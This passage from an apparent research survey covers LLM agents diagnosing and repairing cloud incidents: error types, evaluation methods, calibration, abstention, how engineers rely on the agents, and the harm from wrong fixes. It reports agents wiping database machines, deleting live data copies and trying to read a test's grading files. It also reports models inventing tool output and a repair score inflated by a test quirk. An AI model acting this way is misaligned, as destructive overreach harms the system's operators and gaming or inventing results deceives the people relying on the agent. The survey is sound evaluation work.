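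Agents that stop too early can be made to continue. When Zhang and colleagues made their agent use a fixed number of rounds on the same cases, accuracy rose steadily with the number of rounds. Failed runs were longer in *Beyond Fault Localization*, but the agents there chose when to stop, so the long runs were mostly those in which they had not found a convincing answer. Forcing an agent to continue also has drawbacks. The time taken grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, and evidence can get lost in the longer record.

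Zhang and colleagues propose RCLAgent, which gives each call in a trace to a separate agent and passes only short summaries upwards. Their two categories are the two problems it is meant to solve, so other researchers might have divided the 100 cases differently. In the independent test above, RCLAgent was right in 53.4% of cases, far behind single agents that keep everything in one long record. As its design intends, its accuracy fell only slightly as the chain grew longer, from 56.6% for two links to 52.4% for five, but the same design seems to have led to errors on the easy cases.

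### Do these errors cause the wrong answers?

Riddell and colleagues measured how much worse runs with a given error do than runs without it. They did 48,000 runs on two test sets, using six models that anyone can download, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion. All six are well behind current models. At best, they ranked the right component and fault type first in 31% of the GAIA cases and 3.5% of OpenRCA's market cases, compared with 2% and 0.1% for random guessing.

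Of the 16 kinds of failure that GPT-5, as the judge, looked for in a sample of the runs, the two most common, according to University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary of the study, were citing evidence that did not exist and relying on evidence too weak for the claim. Four others went with the largest losses of accuracy:

- Anchoring: the model plans to check the machines under three services, checks one, and drops the rest.
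- Stalling: reply after reply opens with the same plan and adds almost nothing.
- Arbitrary choice of evidence: the model investigates one login pod although another had the same alerts earlier.
- Failure to update: the Redis example above.

Runs with any one of these failures were right at least 15 percentage points less often than runs without it, a relative difference of at least 45%. For example, accuracy of 35% without the failure and 19% with it would meet both conditions.

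Preventing the failure might not recover the 15 points, because difficult incidents can cause both the failure and the wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, 100 incidents are easy, 100 are hard, and anchoring has no effect on accuracy.

| | Easy incidents | Hard incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with anchoring | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Of these, right | 16 (80%) | 14 (20%) | 30 (33%) |
| Runs without anchoring | 80 | 30 | 110 |
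| Of these, right | 64 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 70 (64%) |

Within each kind of incident, anchored runs do exactly as well as the others. They do 31 points worse overall only because hard incidents lead to more anchoring.

The judge's method may strengthen the association. The judge was instructed to give more weight to an arbitrary choice of evidence if the choice affected the conclusion, which ties the label to the outcome. Its instructions also refer to the answer key as context and include a warning not to mark a failure merely because the model disagreed with the key. Even so, a judge that can see which runs were wrong may look harder for failures in those runs.

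One association in the study is plainly misleading. Runs in which the model blamed a component that had only reported a symptom were right more often than runs in which it did not. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their own set-up, which required three hypotheses from every run, even if the model would otherwise have given only one. A run could therefore be labelled with this error because of a far-fetched third guess, even though its first guess was correct.

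### The model or the harness?

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues attribute wrong diagnoses to the harness. They ran RCA-Agent with five models on all 335 OpenRCA cases, 1,675 runs in total, and between 3.9% and 12.5% of the diagnoses were fully correct. A Claude model answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the cause, and the researchers verified its classifications.

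| Error | All runs | Model with the lowest rate | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up interpretation of the data | 71.2% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| Relevant component or metric skipped | 63.9% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Symptom taken for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2% | 45.4% |
| Code that failed | 27.2% | 1.8% | 65.5% |
| Only one kind of telemetry used | 26.9% | 12.2% | 39.3% |
| Wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0% | 33.9% |
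| No second source consulted | 18.6% | 11.9% | 35.4% |

In the most frequent error, the agent receives correct data but gives a coherent explanation that the values don't support. This differs from inventing an alert that never occurred, and a reader who sees a real number quoted in the diagnosis may not notice the error.

Kim and colleagues argue that the harness causes the most frequent errors, because these errors are common in all five models, which differ in maker, ability and price. The harness, RCA-Agent, does have an obvious weakness, since its controller plans the investigation without seeing the data and receives only the executor's summaries.

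But the models are also all language models released in 2025, so an experiment with one harness can't show whether the harness or the models cause the errors. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the made-up interpretations as a structural property of how models generate text, which would make them a fault of the model. The harness doesn't set a fixed limit on performance either. GPT-5.2 solved 22% of the same cases when Gopal and Krishnan ran it in RCA-Agent.

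Studies that varied both the model and the harness show that a poor harness can waste most of a good model's ability. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, switching harness changed Qwen's accuracy by as much as 37 points, while switching from Qwen to Sonnet in the best kind of harness changed it by 10.8. Huang and colleagues likewise got far better results from GPT-5.5 in Codex than in RCA-Agent. But among the three harnesses that let Qwen investigate freely, the best and worst differed by only two points, so the choice of model mattered about five times as much there.

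The harness also affects which errors occur. The researchers compared how often each error appeared in agents' wrong answers on the 57 RCA-100 incidents, with a score of 1 meaning identical proportions. The same agent on two different models scored 0.95 on average, and different agents scored 0.77. Giving a weak agent a better model would probably make it fail less often, but in much the same ways.

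Huang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the agent's ignorance of the particular system. They describe an experienced engineer at a large cloud company who misdiagnosed an incident for the same reason. The engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52, blamed the database, and had it repaired. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that nothing had improved. The cause was a container whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it ended the incident. The engineer noted that session counts on that system swing with load, and six days later used that knowledge to find a similar fault quickly.

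Some of that knowledge is already in the telemetry. An agent can learn that a metric varies with load by looking at last week's data, but comparison with a healthy period was one of the steps Qwen most often omitted. The engineer's second lesson was that a saturated container on this system slows one particular kind of remote call and then the frontend. The telemetry can't supply that lesson, so it has to come from someone who has seen it happen.

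### What reduced the errors

Removing an error and measuring the change in accuracy is a better test of whether that error causes wrong diagnoses than any association between the two. *Beyond Fault Localization* takes this approach with DiagGuard, a pair of checks added to existing agents without changing how those agents work. The Grounder gives the agent an overview of what the telemetry contains before its first query, so that it doesn't overlook a whole class of components. The Verifier prompts the agent before the investigation to watch for the omissions and misreadings in the catalogue, and when the agent drafts an answer, prompts it to reconcile the draft with the evidence collected so far.

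The rules came from failures on TrainTicket and were left unchanged for tests on other systems. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest and smallest gains are less informative than they look, because the largest came from mABC, which had been right in only 3.5% of cases with that model, and the smallest amounts to two incidents out of 57. The firmest result comes from 400 incidents in the AIOps 2025 set, each of which ThinkDepth.ai diagnosed five times using Doubao.

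| Set-up | First answer right | Right in at least one of five runs | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 43.5% | 62.3% | $0.09 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 65.8% | $0.17 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 67.3% | $0.10 |
| Both | 52.5% | 73.0% | $0.16 |

Repeated runs differed by only a point or two, so the nine-point gain is too large to be explained by that variation. The Grounder accounts for half of the gain and costs a cent. Even with both checks, almost half of the agent's first answers are wrong.

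On the 57 RCA-100 incidents, the checks made seven of eleven types of error significantly rarer. The share of runs in which the agent left a claimed link untested fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, and the share in which it abandoned a source after a failed query fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. The share in which it confused caller with callee did not fall (11.8% before, 13.6% after). The researchers suggest that the checks help agents obtain evidence more than interpret it.

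Kim and colleagues' experiments with prompts support this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, the model with the lowest accuracy, on 70 cases from OpenRCA's bank system. One prompt made the agent write down a hypothesis for every category of metric. Another described the common errors and told the agent to avoid them. The first prompt broadened the search, for instance to memory use, which the agent had previously ignored. But the agent still misinterpreted the data about as often as before, even after acknowledging the warnings in its notes, and neither prompt meaningfully improved diagnosis.

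DiagGuard's Verifier also relies largely on well-timed prompts, and it added four percentage points. The two results can be reconciled, because a test on 70 bank cases could easily miss a gain that small. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 4.4% of them without help, or about three, and a four-point gain would add about three more. The finding that misinterpretation persisted is more reliable, because the error occurred in most runs and a drop would have been easier to detect.

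Kim and colleagues had more success changing the harness. They let RCA-Agent's executor return its code and full output, including error messages, and let the controller pass on its reasoning along with its instructions. Misunderstandings between the two fell by about 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents solved two bank cases instead of none with GPT-5 mini, three instead of one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three instead of two with Solar Pro 2. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 41 cases, so luck could explain gains this small. The time savings are more convincing, with runs finishing 22.3% sooner because the agents repeated fewer failed steps.

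## Can an engineer tell a sound diagnosis from a merely plausible one?

Better harnesses and stronger models reduce errors, but on-call engineers will still receive some wrong diagnoses, and they don't have the correct answer to compare them with. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed in *PACE-LM*, a study of cloud incidents at Microsoft, that a model's wrong root causes usually look correct, so engineers can't reject them at first sight. Following every suggestion would waste time, but ignoring them all would discard the correct ones. A model can also name the right component but explain the incident wrongly.

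### Right service, unsupported explanation

In OpenRCA 2.0, Fang and colleagues report that their 11 models named a truly faulty service in 76.0% of cases on average, and also connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. About one in five of the answers that named a truly faulty service therefore lacked that verified path (14.5 ÷ 76.0).

In about 55% of cases (76.0 − 20.7), the models named a real root cause but missed another or included a service that wasn't at fault. An engineer can't tell from such an answer which of the named causes are correct.

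To label the paths, Fang and colleagues start from the fault they injected and reason forwards, from cause to effect. They call the method PAVE. Applied to the inventory incident, it would go roughly like this:

1. The injection record states that inventory's Service selected no pods.
2. A fault of that kind should make calls to inventory fail. Cart calls inventory, and its errors rose sharply, so the link from inventory to cart stands.
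3. Failures in cart should reach the services that call cart. The frontend does, and it began to show errors, so that link stands too.
4. The frontend is where shoppers see the errors, so the path is complete.

Working backwards from the frontend would be much less certain, because many faults could produce the same errors on the page. But a company can't use the forward method on a real incident until someone has established what broke.

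*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), which describes a May 2026 snapshot of the data, lists 314 cases from the TrainTicket application, 132 from a hotel booking system and 54 from the OpenTelemetry shop. Each case includes telemetry from a healthy period and from the fault, and a graph of how the fault spread. In a typical case, the longest path through the graph has three services. The selection dropped every case whose graph contained a loop, which excludes self-sustaining failures, such as when retries kept Clark and colleagues' test system overloaded.

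A program draws these graphs. *ops-lite*, an anonymous set of 500 cases from the same three applications, describes a program that traces each fault outwards, layer by layer, using a list of each fault type's effects. If such a list omits a real path along which a fault spreads, a sound diagnosis that uses that path will count as ungrounded, so the one-in-five figure may be somewhat too high. *Beyond Fault Localization* points in the same direction as that figure, since its agents identified services better than the links between them.

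An unsupported answer can mislead engineers even when it names the right component. If a model correctly names inventory but says its pods ran out of memory, an engineer who checks their memory will find nothing wrong, and may rule out inventory and investigate cart instead. An engineer who believes the explanation will restart the pods, and the Service will still not select them. Unsupported answers also inflate test scores. Cai and colleagues argue that labeling only the final component can't distinguish evidence-based reasoning from "keyword luck", which may not carry over to a system whose components have different names.

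### The same gap in data pipelines

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, KDD 2027) tests for unsupported answers about data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. In its worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million, and no program has reported an error. A table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's rates, which the payments table uses to convert amounts into dollars, and the mistake passes through the revenue table to the dashboard. The researchers also planted false leads, including a ticket attributing the error to the dashboard's own query.

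Kwok and colleagues count a correct answer as unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted evidence. For example, two agents correctly name the exchange-rate table as the cause of an incident. One has inspected the rates and the payments and traced how the tables depend on each other. The other has read only the dashboard figure and a build log, a third of the accepted evidence, so its answer counts as unsupported.

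Seven commercial models each attempted 64 tasks twice. They found the cause in 48% of attempts on average, and 18% of a typical model's correct answers were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 68.8% correct, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst, with 19.5%, but similar shares of their correct answers were unsupported (14.8% and 16.0%).

"Unsupported" may be too harsh a word for some of these answers. All 75 came from tasks in which the agent saw an explicit error, and none were among the 105 correct diagnoses of silently wrong data. An error message often names what is wrong. When someone renames a column, for example, the next program to use it fails with an error that names that column. In a pilot test, GPT-5 solved every such case while inspecting only 37% of the evidence on average. An engineer would also start from the message, often rightly. When the researchers made the symptom generic,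 accuracy and unsupported answers both fell, which suggests that the models had been relying on the symptom's wording.

The measure has two other weaknesses. An agent gets credit for opening a table even if it doesn't use the contents, and the scoring accepts only one path per task. Kwok and colleagues count seven of the 64 tasks in which an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold.

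The researchers also used this measure to train a model with 30 billion parameters, letting it attempt tasks and rewarding correct answers according to the evidence behind them. On about 500 other tasks, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Training it on example solutions instead lowered its accuracy to 17.1%, and more than half of its correct answers were then unsupported.

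### Does stated confidence help?

Many tools attach a confidence level to a diagnosis. It helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answer is right. Of all the diagnoses a tool gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

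ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Three invented tools each diagnose the same ten incidents and get five right.

| | More confident answers | Less confident answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% on five incidents, three right | 40% on five incidents, two right | 0.15 |
| Tool B | 50% on all ten incidents, five right | None | 0 |
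| Tool C | 80% on five incidents, four right | 20% on five incidents, one right | 0 |

On half of the incidents, Tool A reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. That gap of 0.30 on half of the incidents gives it an ECE of 0.15. Tool B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an engineer decide which answers to follow. Tool C is calibrated and also separates good answers from bad ones, which is what an engineer needs. In practice, ten incidents are far too few to measure this. A tool that is right 80% of the time will get exactly four right in only 41% of groups of five incidents.

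In an early Microsoft study of this problem by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 identified the correct cause in 43.4% of incidents when its prompt included similar past ones, and older models did so in 22–31%. A separate language model judged each proposed cause, so the method would work with any diagnostic tool. It first rated whether the past incidents gave it enough evidence to assess the new one, then rated the proposed cause against them. A final step combined the two ratings into one confidence score. The researchers reported that the scores were well calibrated and that the past incidents contributed to this. The study and its later version, *LM-PACE* (2024), both predate current models and concern causes predicted from written descriptions, not agents that query telemetry.

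No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a current model's stated confidence is calibrated on production incidents. Evidence from other tasks is discouraging. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested models on exam and factual questions and found that their stated confidence reflected how committed they were to an answer more than whether it was correct.

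*ARGUS* (2026), a diagnostic agent for Kubernetes, uses a program instead of the model to assign the confidence label, based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources consulted, such as runbooks (written procedures for known problems) and similar past incidents. This keeps the model from overstating its confidence, but the label measures how smoothly the investigation ran, not whether the diagnosis is correct. The most common error Kim and colleagues found was a made-up interpretation of correct data, and an agent that makes this error after twenty successful queries could still get a high-confidence label.

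Engineers may not know how to use a model's confidence label. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners at Westermo, which makes network devices, assessed a GPT-5.4 agent's reports on failed tests. They found its uncalibrated confidence value difficult to interpret, but wanted low or medium values shown early in the report.

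### Leaving a case open

A tool could also decline to name a cause when the evidence is too weak. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested this on official investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The model requests evidence from a case file over several turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and lists what is missing. In 41 of the 64 main test cases, the official investigators had not determined the cause.

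Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the recorded cause in 84% of the cases. But in 91% of its answers, it presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it, and it closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases. In one case, a small plane lost engine power and hit trees after takeoff. Gemini correctly named the power loss and wrote that its cause could not be determined, but still closed the case.

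In a further test, the researchers deleted either the evidence that a conclusion rested on or the same number of other items. A careful investigator should be much less willing to close the case when the key evidence is missing. Gemini's closing rate was only 7 percentage points lower without the key evidence than without the other items. The gap was 26 points for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 545 example investigations. That training reduced the share of the smaller model's answers that overstated the evidence from 97% to 35%, but the model became too cautious and closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. Further training, which rewarded correct decisions about whether to close a case, raised that to 81%.

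These results come from accident reports. The collection also includes 319 server incidents from a large internet company, but those had no official reports, so GPT-6 Sol labelled which ones could be solved from the evidence. When it later investigated the test incidents under the same rules as the other models, it closed only five of the 39 it had labelled solvable. Bi, Wang and Ma left the server incidents out of their main results, so there still seems to be no reliable test of when a model should decline to diagnose an incident.

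Tests on healthy systems, like the controls in ORCA-Bench, check whether an agent can recognize that nothing is wrong. In *Causely*, the vendor's study, agents without the product used 1.4 to 7.2 times as much time and tokens on a healthy system as on one with a fault, and kept searching until they could present some pattern as an incident. An engineer should therefore be suspicious of a diagnosis that blames a minor oddity after a long search.

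*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a conventional program that can decline to give a diagnosis. Microsoft has used it for three years to find the faulty device or cable behind network incidents in Azure, its cloud. Azure's earlier tools added up weighted scores and reported whatever scored highest as the cause. Large networks always contain some minor faults, so those tools reported a cause even when the network wasn't responsible, and 18–22% of their findings were false positives.

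CoreSec gives each source of evidence a role. To diagnose a cable between a server and its switch, it requires the server's signal that it has lost its connection, and abstains if that signal is missing or out of date. A report that the server's traffic timed out is enough by itself to identify the cable as the cause. Error counters must be consistent with a fault but can't establish one, and recent events on the switch only add support. CoreSec repeats the assessment every five minutes for 16 minutes, in case late data resolves the uncertainty.

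CoreSec's false positives fell below 1% over more than 700,000 incidents. It abstained on 10% of incidents at first, but on only 1.5% in the most recent six months. So a tool can be careful without abstaining often. However, CoreSec only chooses among five kinds of network component, and engineers spent years studying its past mistakes. Writing equivalent rules for every way a web application can fail would be a much larger job, but a harness could apply the same idea to a few common faults.

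### Asking the same question several times

Another warning sign is disagreement between runs. Coding agents using GPT-6 Luna solved about a third of the test cases in some runs but not others, so an engineer who ran them three times would often have seen conflicting answers. Repeat runs take little time or money. Westermo's single agent took about 40 seconds and cost less than one Swedish krona per report, and runs can be done in parallel.

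Agreement between runs of the same model is much weaker evidence, because the runs can share an error. Suppose the noisiest component is the cause of 70 out of 100 incidents, and a model blames it 90% of the time regardless of the actual cause. Three runs will all blame it in about 73 incidents (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73), and they will be right in about 51 of those and wrong in 22. Unanimous answers are therefore right about 70% of the time, compared with at most 66% for a single run.

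Real tools can have biases this strong. Lee and colleagues examined a method whose first answer was the component with the most anomalous metrics in 72% of cases. The method was right in 83% of incidents where that component was the cause and in none of the others. Prompts can also cause shared errors. When Lee and colleagues gave a small model a worked example from an incident with a different cause, 44% of its answers copied the faulty component's name from the example. A tool that adds the same past incident to every prompt could name the same wrong component each time.

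Jansson and colleagues ran two agent designs 30 times on each of two test failures and measured consistency by the size of the largest group of reports with similar conclusions. The six practitioners gave the worst overall rating to the report from the most consistent combination, a single agent on the second failure. With four combinations and one rated report for each, this could be chance, but a tool can reach similar conclusions every time and still be unhelpful.

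### What people do with a wrong suggestion

No published experiment appears to have given on-call engineers a mix of right and wrong AI diagnoses and measured their speed and accuracy on each. Alibaba's trial of BiAn timed engineers with and without the tool but didn't separate the cases where BiAn was wrong.

The closest evidence comes from practitioners at Westermo, though they were discussing failed tests rather than live incidents, and the researchers collected their opinions without testing their performance. In an 80-minute discussion, the practitioners warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after the reader had put the report aside. One said that if the agent calls something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." This kind of mistake is hard to notice because the report rules out a possible cause instead of proposing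 one.

The engineers valued the evidence section of the reports most, because it pointed them to relevant logs before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. Wrong timestamps made some of those logs hard to find. They thought the reports added little for familiar failures and could help more with unfamiliar ones. But readers are also least able to spot a mistake when the failure is unfamiliar.

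*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) studied an AI assistant for on-call staff over 17 weeks. It found that the assistant contributed little when the cause was entirely new, and sometimes suggested something irrelevant from a loosely related runbook. The assistant also drafted changes to the runbooks, and human reviewers kept its errors out of them. However, an engineer handling an outage usually has less time to check the assistant's work than someone reviewing documentation.

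Experiments in other fields suggest that people often follow wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and made no statistically significant difference on the others. The questions were difficult, and the participants were not engineers with a live system to check, but if engineers are as bad at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, their review is a poor safeguard.

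*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* found that models' summaries of security incidents left out critical details in 35% of cases and contained inaccuracies in 42%. Analysts who worked with the models still needed less effort to write summaries, and their summaries were more readable and consistent. This result may not carry over to root cause analysis, because correcting a summary of known events is probably easier than noticing that a diagnosis is wrong.

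*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes slipping deliberately wrong AI advice into people's work to see whether they catch it. A company can test its own on-call engineers this way, and a practice incident built from old telemetry would be safer for this than a real outage.

### Checks that take minutes

An engineer can test a proposed cause with a few queries. In the inventory incident, some methods wrongly blamed cart and others correctly blamed inventory's Service, so it shows how well each check can distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a correct one.

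| Check | Cart | Inventory's Service |
|---|---|---|
| Did its trouble start before the shoppers' errors? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it healthy beforehand? | Yes, with an error rate of 1.7% | Yes, with about 1,450 requests a minute |
| Does it explain every symptom? | No, inventory's address was refusing connections | Yes |
| What would disprove it? | Inventory refuses other programs too | The Service has pods to send requests to |

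The first two checks eliminate some possible causes but don't distinguish between those that remain. A cause has to come before its symptom, so the timing check eliminates anything that went wrong later, but plenty of harmless changes also happen before an incident. The engineer may need individual log lines, because a chart with one point per minute can't show which of two events a second apart came first. To check whether a component was healthy beforehand, the engineer looks at the same metric an hour or a day earlier. This eliminates components that always look bad, such as the Ad service, whose errors barely changed during the disk fault.

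When a system runs several copies of a component, an engineer can also check a diagnosis by comparing them. If a model blames one pod for high processor use but the other pods running that component are equally busy, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a rise in traffic or a new release. One of the OpenRCA labels that Traversal criticised fails this check.

An engineer can check a diagnosis by listing the symptoms and looking for any it doesn't explain. Sometimes the model's own explanation contradicts its diagnosis. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which a small model's explanation suggested a problem upstream of a group of Tomcat web servers, but its diagnosis named one of those servers as the cause.

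The most useful way to check a diagnosis is to ask what would prove it wrong. If cart is broken, other programs should still be able to connect to inventory, so a failed test connection from another pod could rule out cart. If the suspected fault is in inventory's Service, the test is to list the Service's endpoints. An engineer can ask the agent to propose such a test with its diagnosis, but should run the test personally or read its raw output. The University of Waterloo summary of reasoning failures includes models that make up a tool's output and then treat it as fact.

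## What happens when a fix is built on a wrong diagnosis?

A wrong diagnosis does little damage until someone acts on it, and some actions help even when the diagnosis is wrong. Engineers can move programs off a failing machine without knowing which part of it failed, and they can undo the latest release without knowing which line of code was bad. These mitigations restore service without a full diagnosis, and Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *STRATUS* that companies usually work out the root cause later for this reason. A repair removes the cause, so it has to reach the right component. In the inventory incident, restarting cart would neither restore service nor remove the cause, because inventory's Service would still have no pods behind it.

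Clark and colleagues measured how often a fix works after a wrong diagnosis. In SREGym, an agent submits its diagnosis and then tries to fix the live system, without learning whether the diagnosis was right. These are the results without background noise:

| Agent and model | Right diagnoses | Successful fixes | Fixed after a right diagnosis | Fixed after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
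| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

About 30% of the successful fixes by the Stratus agent running on Sonnet 4.6 followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to an action that usually clears it. In other cases it detected that the failure persisted and tried a new hypothesis. Fixes succeeded 28 to 46 percentage points more often when the diagnosis was right, although some of that gap probably exists because hard problems make both the diagnosis and the fix more likely to fail.

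Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a wrong fix. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) gives the example of a fault in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, on the path the cart service depends on. An agent can correctly name cart as the affected service and restart it, but the DNS fault will still be there. Fu and colleagues report that between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents in that study still received an invalid recovery action.

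### How a wrong fix does harm

Often a wrong fix only wastes time. Stratus on Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts at a fix after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. If each attempt took five minutes, the wrong diagnosis would prolong the outage by about ten minutes. People lose time this way too. In Huang and colleagues' example, the engineer had a database repaired when a container was at fault, and learned half an hour later that nothing had improved.

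A wrong fix can also clear the symptom and leave the fault in place. Suppose a program leaks memory and crashes every six hours. An engineer blames a burst of traffic and restarts the program, the alert clears, and the team closes the incident. Six hours later the program crashes again. Agents often use restarts too, which made up 29–40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made in SREGym.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version, based on a real incident at a university computing centre. After someone rebuilt a server, its identity no longer matched the one in a central registry, and the registry's clients lost access to its data. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped there, without comparing the keys that the label was supposed to summarise.

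Some fixes destroy the evidence that would have shown the real cause. Restarting a program erases what it held in memory, and deleting a pod can erase its logs unless the company copies them elsewhere. Inspecting a system can also destroy evidence. SQLite, a small database program, can keep recent changes in a separate file called a write-ahead log. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, agents had to recover data from such a file, but opening the database first could make SQLite discard it. Thirteen of the 18 combinations of agent and model made this mistake in at least one attempt.

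At worst, the fix widens the outage. After a network fault in a Cassandra database, which keeps copies of its data on several machines, one agent wiped a machine to force it to rejoin the others. This removed data without fixing the network. Another agent deleted live copies of the data. Such commands were rare. A language model reviewed the logs of 515 runs and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and 22 of those 27 were attempts to look at the test's own grading files. But a run contains dozens of commands, and a single destructive one can widen the outage.

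### Knight Capital, 2012

The failure of the trading firm Knight Capital, which involved no language model, shows how much a mistaken fix by people can cost. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the events. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a yes-or-no order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had already bought or sold enough shares because a change in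 2005 had disabled the part that made it stop.

While looking for the problem's source, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Marked orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. If the eight servers handled equal numbers of marked orders, the fraction that went wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. The order doesn't include an estimate of how much the removal added to the loss.

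The SEC doesn't record what the staff were thinking, but undoing the latest release is a sensible first step when a system fails right after one. The release had started the trouble, but the fault was that one server lacked the new code, so removing that code from the other servers spread the fault to them. Knight could have stopped the losses without any diagnosis by disconnecting the servers from the market, but its staff had no guidance on when to do that.

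Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a "Power Peg disabled" error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

### Reports of AI agents doing damage

The most widely reported case involving an AI agent happened at Amazon, which disputes the account. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, four unnamed people told the Financial Times that a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the report's central claim, that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

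Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access. It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. The Decoder quotes the company as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The Financial Times also reported a second incident, but Amazon says the claim that this incident affected its cloud business is entirely false.

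The two accounts are partly compatible, since the engineer's access may have been too broad and the agent may also have used it badly. Neither account explains what problem Kiro was trying to solve or whether it had misunderstood that problem. Deleting an environment can be a reckless response even to a correct diagnosis, so the case is evidence about permissions rather than diagnosis.

A clearer example of a wrong diagnosis comes from Anthropic, where Claude repeatedly advised adding servers after a cache failure. More servers would not have fixed the failure, but an engineer caught the mistake.

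Larger collections of reports describe the damage better than its cause. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 reported safety failures of coding agents, of which 326 (60%) did high or critical damage. According to a review, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), these failures came from 16,586 issue reports, and over 65% happened during bug fixing or setup. People are more likely to report serious failures than harmless ones, so the true share of severe failures is probably below 60%. The figures also don't separate agents that misread a problem from agents that understood it and ran a careless command.

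### Does clearing the alert count as a fix?

Tests of repair give very different impressions depending on what they accept as success.

| Test | The fix succeeds if | Agent and model | Right diagnoses | Successful fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | Stratus, GPT-4o | 34.6% | 69.2% |
| ITBench | The alert clears | Stratus, GPT-4o | Not reported | 50.0% |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% |
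| Incident-Arena | The service holds up under traffic and after a restart, with no forbidden changes | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Not graded | 64.3% |

The first two rows are out of date, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The nearest figure for diagnosis on ITBench's kind of task is 56.2%, the top score on ITBench-AA in November 2026, from a much newer model. AIOpsLab used different problems for diagnosis (26) and for repair (13), so its two percentages are only loosely comparable.

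The ITBench score overstates how well Stratus fixes faults. Stratus fixed nine of 18 problems, but eight of those fixes relied on a quirk of the test. The program that injected the fault couldn't recognise a pod after a restart, so restarting the failing pods one by one made the fault disappear. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

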